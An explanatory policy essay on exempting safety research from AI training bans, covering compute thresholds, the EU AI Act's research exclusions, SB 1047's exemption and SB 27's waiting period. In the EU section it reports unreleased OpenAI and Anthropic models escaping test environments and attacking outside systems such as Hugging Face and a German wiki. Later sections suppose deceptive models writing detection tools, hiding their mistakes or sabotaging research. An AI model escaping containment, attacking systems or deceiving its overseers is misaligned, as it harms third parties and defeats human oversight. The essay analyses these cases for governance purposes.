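# Exemptions for safety research under bans on AI training

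## Why a ban on AI training has to decide about safety research

A training ban is any rule that forbids, caps or delays the training or internal use of AI models above a stated level. Most are still proposals, ranging from state bills that would make developers wait before using their newest models to a draft treaty under which the United States and China would stop all large training runs. Some people train and probe powerful models to make them safe, and nearly all of these bans would stop that work too unless they included an exemption. An exemption is a provision that lets named research go ahead despite the ban.

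Safety research covers three kinds of work. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Dangerous-capability research measures, or deliberately brings out, a model's ability or tendency to cause serious harm. A ban on training affects these three kinds of work very unevenly because of how developers build a model.

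### How developers build a model, and what FLOP count

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In pre-training, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use, so the developer trains it further on a smaller amount of more carefully chosen material. This stage is called post-training, and further training of any existing model is commonly called fine-tuning. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Inference means using the finished model to get answers. It does not change the parameters, but it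 can still use a lot of chip time.

The standard measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training runs, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is about eleven weeks of work for 10,000 of those chips at full speed.

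People who draft bans have good reasons to set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate this number before a run starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It rises with cost, so a threshold spares small laboratories. Models that took more computation to train also tend to be more capable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a pause, gives much the same reasons but concedes that the number is only an indirect proxy for risk.

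Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds mainly as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They also accepted using thresholds to trigger precautionary restrictions, but only if a regulator could lift them later. A ban prohibits all training above the threshold unless it is exempt, so the review of exemptions is one of the few points at which anyone takes a closer look.

Training compute has also become a less reliable filter since 2024. Heim and Koessler left fine-tuning out of the count, partly because it usually took about 1% of the computation of pre-training (14% in the largest case they knew). Since then, much of the progress has moved to post-training, a shift that the International AI Safety Report 2026 also describes, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. In Anthropic's own figures, three versions of its Claude Sonnet model (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had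 almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Most Claude models of 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order had required developers to report to the government.

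Drafters can respond by counting post-training as well, lowering the ceiling, or both. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that if a little fine-tuning can make an existing model dangerous, then the dangerous amount of computation is small. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants an international halt.) Better algorithms are another reason to lower the ceiling. According to one 2024 estimate, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed ceiling becomes in effect ten times looser after a little over two years. A ban therefore has to tighten to stay effective, and each time it does, it covers more safety research.

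### What the research needs

Interpretability research can mostly use models that already exist. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the internal activity of a finished model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained a separate network to split that activity into millions of features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in several languages. When the researchers raised that feature far above its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This kind of research requires running the model, access to its internals, and training the separate network. A cap aimed at giant training runs would allow it, but a very low cap with a loose definition of "AI model" might not, because the largest of these separate networks take substantial training.

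Testing for dangerous capabilities often requires no training. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, let AI agents use more computation on each task than standard tests allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the higher limits changed how capable the models appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing. A ban on training would not affect this experiment, but a ban on the internal use of new models would, as would one that rationed inference. Other safety research does require training. Barnett and Scher ask how much more dangerous post-training can make an existing model. To find out by experiment, someone has to do the post-training and so create what the ban exists to prevent.

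Alignment research usually involves changing a model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a weak supervisor trains a stronger system, as humans may one day have to do. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a small model, about the level of GPT-2, including its mistakes. GPT-4 outperformed the small model, and with an adjustment to the training objective it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The result is encouraging for supervision, but it is also a way to use poor data to get more ability out of a model. When part of a piece of safety research makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build, that part is called capability spillover, and the history of learning from human feedback provides much fuller evidence of it.

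How much of this work a ban stops depends on how much computation the work needs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). By that rule, fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than one A100 chip does in six hours and far below every proposed ceiling. A full course of post-training for a model of GPT-4's size takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, using the old figure of 1% of training compute. That is twice what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for post-training.

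Some safety research requires training a new model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. It was then hard to teach the models the missing material. Training a model of about that size on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Testing whether the method still works at the scale of GPT-4 would take a run a thousand times larger, which any serious training ban would cover. Research on what to include in pre-training data depends on an exemption more than any other safety research.

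### What the halt is for

Many supporters of a halt want it to allow time for safety research. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty closes with the hope that there will be time for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds". Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this for himself, regards alignment research on actual AI systems as the key goal of holding capabilities back. Barnett and Scher would lift a halt once humanity has justified confidence that further development will not end in catastrophe, which they expect to take years or decades of focused work. If the ban also stops that work, it is hard to see how the condition for lifting it could be met.

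Permitted and forbidden work are hard to tell apart because they use the same chips, much the same code and often the same people. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning, which is also when they learn to be helpful, honest and harmless. A laboratory with permission to train for honesty has most of what it needs to train for coding, and an inspector who only counts FLOP will not be able to tell which it is doing.

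The case for a broad exemption is that it would speed up safety research. Carlsmith argues that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a halt that relies on them alone may have to last a very long time. If AI systems are to do much of the research, the rules must provide inference compute and access to sufficiently capable models. He also doubts that a halt could last for decades, because algorithmic research is so hard to police from outside. He thinks a few years is more realistic, which makes it important to use that time well. Carlsmith also weighs the harms of delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than misaligned AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he calculates that delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere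 between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks research can easily achieve that for at least a few years, but a halt without research would need another way to reduce the risk.

However, each exempt project is another place from which a useful technique can leak. At the pace of progress above, a leaked method that halves the computation needed for a given performance brings an illicit project forward by about eight months. A generous exemption can therefore use up the time in which the safety research was meant to happen. That risk favours a narrow exemption, limited to a few supervised projects on stated questions. MIRI's draft, for example, lets an international body authorise specialised runs for narrow safety purposes. The weak point of a narrow exemption is supervision. Within one country, Carlsmith notes, a regulator can judge a developer's safety case without building any AI, much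 as aviation authorities certify aircraft they do not make. Supervision between rival countries is much harder, because a Chinese inspector who reads an American laboratory's safety case also learns its secrets.

Some people would allow no exemption. If alignment research using present methods is hopeless, or likely to produce capability breakthroughs, then permitting it adds danger and little benefit. A rule that stops everything is also simpler to write and verify. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI would have humanity use the time gained by a ban to raise human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result, although Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research. Carlsmith replies that biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, and that the enhanced researchers would very likely have to experiment on real AI systems eventually,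 which would raise the question of an exemption again.

Whether to exempt safety research depends largely on how long the halt is expected to last. If it is expected to last thirty years, a ban can forbid nearly everything for the first ten and still leave time for safety research. But the evidence about algorithms suggests that it is safer to plan for three years, which is too short to postpone that research. This favours an exemption, but a strict one, because a single leak matters more when the halt is shorter.

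### Six questions for any exemption

"Some exemption" leaves nearly everything open. The same questions arise for AI laws and for the older bans on chemical weapons and commercial whaling, which also let certain research through:

1. What is exempt? A rule can name a purpose ("safety research"), a kind of experiment, or a particular institution.
2. Who decides, and when? The researcher may simply declare that the work qualifies. Or an outside body may have to approve a written plan before the work starts, which is protocol approval.
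3. What is the computation ceiling, meaning the most computation an exempt project may use?
4. What containment must there be? Containment means measures that keep a model, its actions and the findings about it inside the place where researchers study it.
5. Who carries the burden of proof, and to what standard?
6. How does revocation work? Somebody must be able to withdraw a permission, and the rule should settle what then happens to a model that already exists.

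The fifth involves the burden and standard of proof, either of which can decide a case on its own. The burden of proof is the duty to show that a condition is met, and it falls on either the researcher or the regulator. The standard of proof is how strong that showing must be.

Suppose a laboratory asks to repeat the data-filtering experiment at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the rule exempts research that will not advance capabilities. Small pilot runs found nothing worrying, but nobody has tried the experiment at this scale. On a fair reading of the evidence, there is a 70% chance that the run will not advance capabilities. Whoever bears the burden of proof must show a probability of at least 90%. If the regulator must prove that the run would advance capabilities, it can show only a 30% chance, so the run goes ahead. If the researcher must instead prove that it would not, the same evidence falls short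 at 70%, and the run is blocked.

Under the lower standard of "more likely than not", a 70% chance that the work is harmless is enough for the researcher, a 30% chance that it is harmful is not enough for the regulator, and the run goes ahead whoever carries the burden of proof. In general, with a standard *s* above one half, the burden decides every case in which the chance that the work is harmless lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. A 90% standard makes that range 10% to 90%. Regulators seldom put numbers on these chances, but nobody knows the outcome of research in advance, so many honest applications will fall in that range.

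A demanding standard that puts the burden of proof on the researcher is thus close to having no exemption, even if the rule's text includes one. Carlsmith wants developers to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and a neutral third party to certify them. But he warns against requiring formal proof or near-total consensus before a halt can end, because the other risks continue in the meantime. A laboratory seeking an exemption also faces the problem that the evidence needed to raise its 70% to 90% may only come from the run it is asking to do.

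## The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047: exemptions the developer claims for itself

A law can avoid that problem by not requiring an application. The developer decides whether its work qualifies, and the authorities may check later. The European Union's AI Act treats research this way, as did early versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. The Act regulates AI products, and SB 1047 would mainly have required developers of very large models to take precautions. Neither is a training ban, but anyone who wants a light-touch ban would probably start by copying one of them.

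### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

Two paragraphs of Article 2 exclude research from the EU AI Act; Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. Article 2(6), here called the sole-purpose exclusion, covers models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8), here called the pre-market exclusion, covers any research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

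The pre-market exclusion is much broader because it has no purpose test. A company building a chatbot for sale qualifies on the same terms as a university. Recital 25 of the Act, which gives the legislators' reasons (text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*), cites freedom of science but also mentions "product-oriented research". It adds that the ordinary duties apply once a system reaches the market.

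Both exclusions have limits. Pre-market work must still comply with other EU law, such as data protection. The pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. The paper warns that the line between laboratory and real world is often blurred. The exclusion also ends earlier than many academics would expect, because supplying a model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity can count as placing it on the market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that ordinary ways of publishing research can subject people to the Act's duties without their knowing that it covers them.

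Within those limits a developer needs no permission, so there is none to revoke. Article 2 sets no ceiling on computation and no containment rules.

The EU AI Act covers an AI *system* once someone markets it or puts it into service, which includes the developer's own first use. It covers a general-purpose *model*, the kind behind chatbots, only after someone places it on the market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and study it with hardly any duties under the Act.

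The pre-market exclusion may not cover a laboratory that uses an unreleased model internally, for example to write the company's code. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exclusion as ending when the model is first deployed, even inside the company. On that reading, planning, pre-training and post-training stay outside the Act, but internal use falls under it unless research is the sole purpose. Apollo Research concedes that the position of general-purpose models remains uncertain. Recital 97 suggests otherwise, because it lifts the duties on models when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

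Official guidance has not settled the matter. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether this counted as real-world testing, since nobody had meant to test anything on Hugging Face. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. "That is not enough for legal certainty," replied Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks nobody can read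 the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an escaped model. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, where a similar incident had occurred, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Legislators did not fix this when they first amended the Act. The amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its only changes to Article 2 were to the provisions on regulated products and data protection, so both research exclusions remain as they were. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists no other amendment.

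### What SB 1047 asked developers to rule out

SB 1047 took a different approach. Why a company wanted to train a model made no difference; what counted was what the model would be able to do. In March 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and others likely to perform as well. Before training one, the developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), this meant that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability", or might come close to having one. The bill listed four:

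- enabling someone to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage;
- doing at least $500 million of damage on its own, through conduct that would be criminal in a human;
- posing other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. But the developer had to leave a margin for safety, allow for changes after training, and count abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out.

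A developer that reached a positive determination certified it under penalty of perjury, stated its grounds, and sent the certificate to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, without having to wait for an answer. A developer that could not reach a positive determination could usually still train, but only after putting cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place. It could not begin if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It had to test the model after training, and could claim the determination at that point if the results were good.

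That spring the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and reworded the standard. The developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. Opponents claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" the safety of every possible use, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists among the false claims about the bill. A model also qualified if its developer expected it to score lower on the relevant benchmarks, and to be no more capable in general, than either a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had the exemption. One exempt model could therefore be the basis for exempting many others. *Thoughts on SB 1047* expected exemptions to be common.

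Under SB 1047, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements. This protection did not cover an "unreasonable" exemption, in which the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A problem was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or a recognised standards or testing body had already identified it. California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

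### Why the Assembly committee removed the exemption

In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the committee objected that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and described a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer has to train a model to find out whether it qualifies but may not train it until it knows. The committee also argued that it made little sense to exempt some large models from every requirement when the bill assumed that all models above a certain size are inherently risky.

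The Chamber was right that an exemption claimed before training rests on a forecast, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. But its conclusion that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models "altogether" does not follow, because a developer could take the precautions, train and test the model, and claim the exemption afterwards. The committee repeated the Chamber's argument without pointing this out, though the committee's own objection is stronger. If the precautions are cheap compared with a training run that costs over $100 million, exempting anyone gains little.

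The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor put the same duties on every developer of a covered model before training. Its rules on use kept a narrow allowance for research. They required the developer to assess the model's dangers before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model. Studying a model to see whether it deceives people would probably have counted as evaluation, but using it to supervise the training of another model, which is also alignment research, probably would not have.

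### One model under both laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, announces that the model is "for alignment research", and studies it for nine months. The company then starts selling access to it in Europe and California.

Under the EU AI Act, the announcement makes almost no difference, because the pre-market exclusion covers the training run whether the company intends to study alignment or build a new chatbot. Article 52 could give the Commission early warning. It requires the provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of the provider learning that it will. But the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market, so a company with no declared plan to sell can argue that it is not a provider yet.

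The duties begin with the sale, and for a model of this size they include risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can't be sure of hearing about the model until then. Before the sale, it would have to learn of the model through a leak or an accident, and it might not notice an accident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that when OpenAI's agents took over the wiki in 2026, outside researchers noticed before OpenAI or the AI Office did.

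Selling the model would not show that the company had broken the law, because the training was lawful whatever its purpose. Only the nine months of internal use are open to dispute, and only if staff used the model for something besides research. Article 2 does not assign the burden of proof. The Commission would presumably have to show that the Act applied before it could impose a fine, while the company would have to support its claim that research was the sole purpose. The company would hold nearly all the evidence, such as usage logs and business plans. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who spoke to MLex, regards fines as the AI Office's most powerful tool. The Act also lets the Commission request a recall and fine a company that refuses, but a recall does little about a model that was never put on the market.

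Under SB 1047, as it stood in the spring of 2024, labeling the training run "for alignment research" would not have exempted the company. To claim the exemption, it would have had to certify before training that the model would be harmless, and explain why. The state would therefore have known about the run from the start, although no official had to check the reasoning before training began. Because the bill tested foreseeability at release, a danger that a rival had identified during those nine months would have counted against the company when it later sold the model. To win in court, the Attorney General would still have had to show that the exemption was unreasonable, but could have challenged a dated, sworn statement of the company's grounds.

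The same exemption would have been useless for much safety research. Dangerous-capability research sometimes deliberately brings out the abilities that the developer had to rule out. Nobody could honestly have certified such a model as harmless, so the work would have needed the full precautions. That seems right, but it means SB 1047 exempted weak models rather than research.

### Whether to trust the developer

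Speed is the most practical argument for self-declaration. Research plans change as results come in, and a team that needs a new approval for each change will do fewer experiments. An approving office would also have to hire from the same small pool of people who can do the research. Another argument is academic freedom, since an official who approves research plans also decides which questions scientists may ask. Small teams also can't handle much paperwork. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, made a related promise that the bill's author was working to keep the tests "minimally burdensome".

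The point about small teams was weak in California, where the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. It is much stronger for a ban with a ceiling low enough that a university group might reach it. But self-declaration still leaves small teams with the legal risk, because they have to work out alone whether they qualify, which is the complaint in *Beware!*. A large company can pay lawyers to do that.

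A sole purpose is also very hard to check. The training run looks the same either way, and purposes change. A company may sincerely train a model for research and then discover that the model is worth billions, in which case the original declaration was true and protected nobody. A court can judge the design of a research programme instead of its stated aim, as the International Court of Justice did with Japanese whaling, but it does so years after the fact. (California's SB 27, which would allow safety work during a waiting period, runs into the same difficulty.)

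Declaring what a model will be able to do avoids the question of motive, but it requires the developer to predict the model's abilities. The Claude Sonnet figures suggest that developers can forecast how well a raw model will predict text much better than they can forecast its abilities after post-training. In a later analysis that looked back on SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning about "sudden leaps in AI capabilities". The 30-day rule for honest mistakes was a sensible response to this uncertainty, but it helped only if the developer noticed the mistake within a month of finishing the model.

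These weaknesses are tolerable in a law about products, where most of the harm comes after the sale and the full duties apply by then. People support a training ban because they think the danger starts earlier. Training always comes before sale, so a ban that copied the EU's pre-market exclusion would forbid nothing. A ban that copied the sole-purpose exclusion would forbid some training, but any laboratory could avoid it by claiming a research purpose. The exemption would hold until a regulator, with little evidence, disproved the claim. SB 1047's sworn certificate would work best in a training ban. It would be a small burden on an honest team and would put a reasoned prediction on file before the run. But if the prediction is wrong, the forbidden model will already exist by the time anyone finds out, and a fine of 10% of its cost would come too late to prevent that.

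## California's SB 27: safety work allowed during a waiting period

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better AI models. It lets developers build a model and limits how they use it afterwards, whereas the earlier SB 1047 asked them to predict whether a model would be dangerous before they built it. For some time after finishing a new model, the largest companies could not use it to speed up their own AI development, but the bill's exemption for safety research would let them use it for safety work straight away.

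California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sponsors the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed analysis so far. They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants to slow it down. They want the bill to pass and advised the Secure AI Project on it. Most of their criticisms are that the bill is too weak.

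### Two limits on a handful of companies

SB 27's two main limits apply only to a "very large frontier developer", a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, including computation and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) puts the number of such companies at five. Universities and small nonprofit laboratories are well below the spending threshold, so the exemption matters only for safety research inside the biggest companies. Much safety research happens there because those companies have the newest models first.

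One limit caps the share of a company's computation that can go to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The other is a deployment lag, during which a developer may not use its new model for its own AI research and development. The lag applies to models above 10²⁵ FLOP and starts when the developer last changes the model's weights. Both limits would take effect on 1 April 2027.

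The bill leaves blank the two numbers that matter most, the percentage for the cap and the length of the lag. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, shows how much the cap's percentage matters. Its example is an imaginary company that uses 64% of its computation to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Capping capabilities work at about 20% would raise the share for customers to 51% and the share for other research to 11%, while a 60% cap would barely affect the company. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a delay of about a year in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research set off extremely fast progress.

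From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could restrict AI progress in other ways, or require leading AI developers to use a minimum share of their computation for safety. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the office could intervene if it found progress accelerating fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could also work out alternatives with the companies.

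### Where the waiting period comes from

The waiting period became prominent a week before the bill, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for federal-style legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for speed limits on self-improvement. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, which is uncontroversial. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. To separate the two, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

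The idea predates Amodei's essay. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed domestic pacing measures, including limits on the models that companies use for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by elifland and romeo from six days before Amodei's essay, defines a lag as a rule that a company must do its AI research with models at least a certain number of months old. The post recommends combining a lag with a compute cap, as SB 27 does, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag does more once AI systems are doing most of the research.

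A waiting period slows progress less than one might expect, because research continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Assuming the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Both estimates use the same model of AI progress, from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic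 is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he says he thinks the company needs to stop, not slow down slightly.

### What the exemption allows

During the waiting period, a developer may train its new model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security. It may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research and development, or use the model's output to "materially improve" the architecture or training of frontier models.

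This list covers all three kinds of safety research. Dangerous-capability research is evaluation. Interpretability research either examines the new model, which is also evaluation, or uses it as an assistant, which counts as running it for safety. Alignment research can also use the permission to train. A project can start without an application or an official's agreement that it is safety research.

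This arrangement is attractive because it gives safety researchers a head start. It fits Carlsmith's argument for using AI systems as alignment researchers, since the safety team would have the best available model for the first few weeks while the capabilities team still used its predecessor. But if the new model is only slightly better than the old one, as Gould and Bostock assume when they explain why the lag achieves so little, the head start gives the safety team only a slight advantage.

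Putting the newest model on safety work first is also risky. One reason for a waiting period is that nobody yet knows whether the model is trustworthy, and a deceptive model could do a lot of damage if it wrote the tools meant to detect deception. The exemption would be safer if developers had to finish basic tests before using the model to do safety research, though they could start studying the model itself immediately.

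### The interpretability tool that speeds up training

The exemption's restriction on outputs deals directly with capability spillover. Suppose the lag is 60 days, the low end of Amodei's range. On day 5 the new model writes a program that tracks how a model's internal features change during training, and the safety team uses it to look for early signs of deception. On day 20 an engineer notices from the results that many training steps change almost nothing. Skipping them would cut the cost of the next training run by 20%.

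Writing the program and using it to look for deception were both lawful. Using it to skip training steps would be unlawful, even if everyone involved had sincerely meant to do safety research, because that would use something the new model generated to materially improve a training process. This rule is a real advance on the sole-purpose exclusion in the EU AI Act. It is also stricter than Anthropic's voluntary promise, which only rules out research "aimed at" improving the capabilities of future models.

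On day 61, however, the company may use the program for any purpose. In this case, the exemption delays the spillover by 40 days but does not prevent it. That may be enough for a bill meant to slow AI development. A ban meant to last for years would need to restrict outputs for as long as the ban lasts.

Suppose instead that the engineer never touches the program, but reads the safety team's results, sees that many steps are wasted, and writes her own code to skip them. It is unclear whether her idea counts as something the model generated. If it does, everyone who saw the results has to avoid acting on them until day 60, and no inspector could tell whether they had. If it doesn't, the restriction is very easy to get around. The practical solution would be to keep the safety team's findings from the people who train the next model, but that is containment, and it would cut the safety team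 off from the colleagues who most need to hear about problems.

The word "materially" is also unclear. A 20% saving is clearly material and a 0.1% saving isn't, but a company could make ten separate savings of 1% each, which add up to almost 10%, and argue that none of them was material by itself. Lifland and colleagues like the bill's definition of the lag but think it may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

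### Other borderline uses

*Grading the next model for honesty.* Alignment researchers want to use a strong new model to supervise the training of the next one, for instance by scoring its answers for honesty. This looks like safety work, but the scores are outputs of the new model, and they would go straight into the training of a frontier model. If they make the next model more honest, they have improved a training process in the ordinary sense of the words. Read literally, the restriction on outputs would forbid much of what alignment research aims to do. The final version of SB 1047 had a similar gap. Limiting the restriction to changes that make models more capable or cheaper to train would fix most of this, although some methods do that and make models safer at the same time.

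*Testing whether the model can do AI research.* This is an important dangerous-capability test because the bill is aimed at models that can improve AI systems by themselves. An evaluator might give the new model real training code and ask it to make the code faster. If the model succeeds, the company learns that it is dangerous and also gets faster training code. The company could keep the score and restrict access to the code until the lag ends. Evaluators could avoid the problem by using an outdated or artificial codebase, but the test would be less realistic.

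*Watching other AI agents.* A company may use the new model to monitor older models doing AI research, because that is a security use. Better monitoring would speed up research by letting the company run more of those agents with less human supervision. But forbidding this use would be perverse, because the waiting period would then leave the company using its second-best model to look for sabotage. The cap still limits how much computation the agents can use.

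The developer may keep training the new model during the waiting period, but every change to the weights restarts the 60-day wait. Suppose the safety team discovers on day 50 that the model hides its mistakes, and retrains it the same day to fix this. The repaired model becomes available for AI research on day 110. If a saved copy of the unrepaired model counts as a separate model, the company can use that copy on day 60, so it would have an incentive to choose the version that hides its mistakes. Amodei's version of the wait avoids this because it applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a repair would not usually qualify. But somebody would have to judge which capability gains are significant, and companies would release many updates they call minor.

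*Letting the model help to train itself.* A model can write its own practice problems and grade its own attempts. The exemption permits training, but this use also automates part of AI development. If it counts as training, a company could let its newest model improve itself for months during the waiting period. The cap would still limit the computation used, but of the borderline uses, this one most needs an explicit answer in the bill's text, because it is close to what the bill's supporters most want to slow down.

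### Monthly reports and a minimum for safety

Developers would publish a monthly "frontier visibility report" covering their models' capabilities, how they divide their computation, and surveys of staff about, among other things, how much AI speeds up their work. Newsweek lists three categories of computation: risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The surveys may be more useful than the computation figures for enforcing the lag. If engineers report a sudden jump in speed two weeks after the company finished a new model, the state has a reason to question the company.

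The categories give companies a strong incentive to label work as safety. For example, the state might set the cap at 20% and the safety minimum at 10%, and exclude risk mitigation from the cap. Suppose a project to make models follow instructions more reliably takes 3% of a company's computation. If the company reports it as risk mitigation instead of research and development, it keeps 3 of the 20 points free for capabilities research and meets almost a third of the safety minimum. The company could defend either label, because a model that follows instructions better is both safer and more useful.

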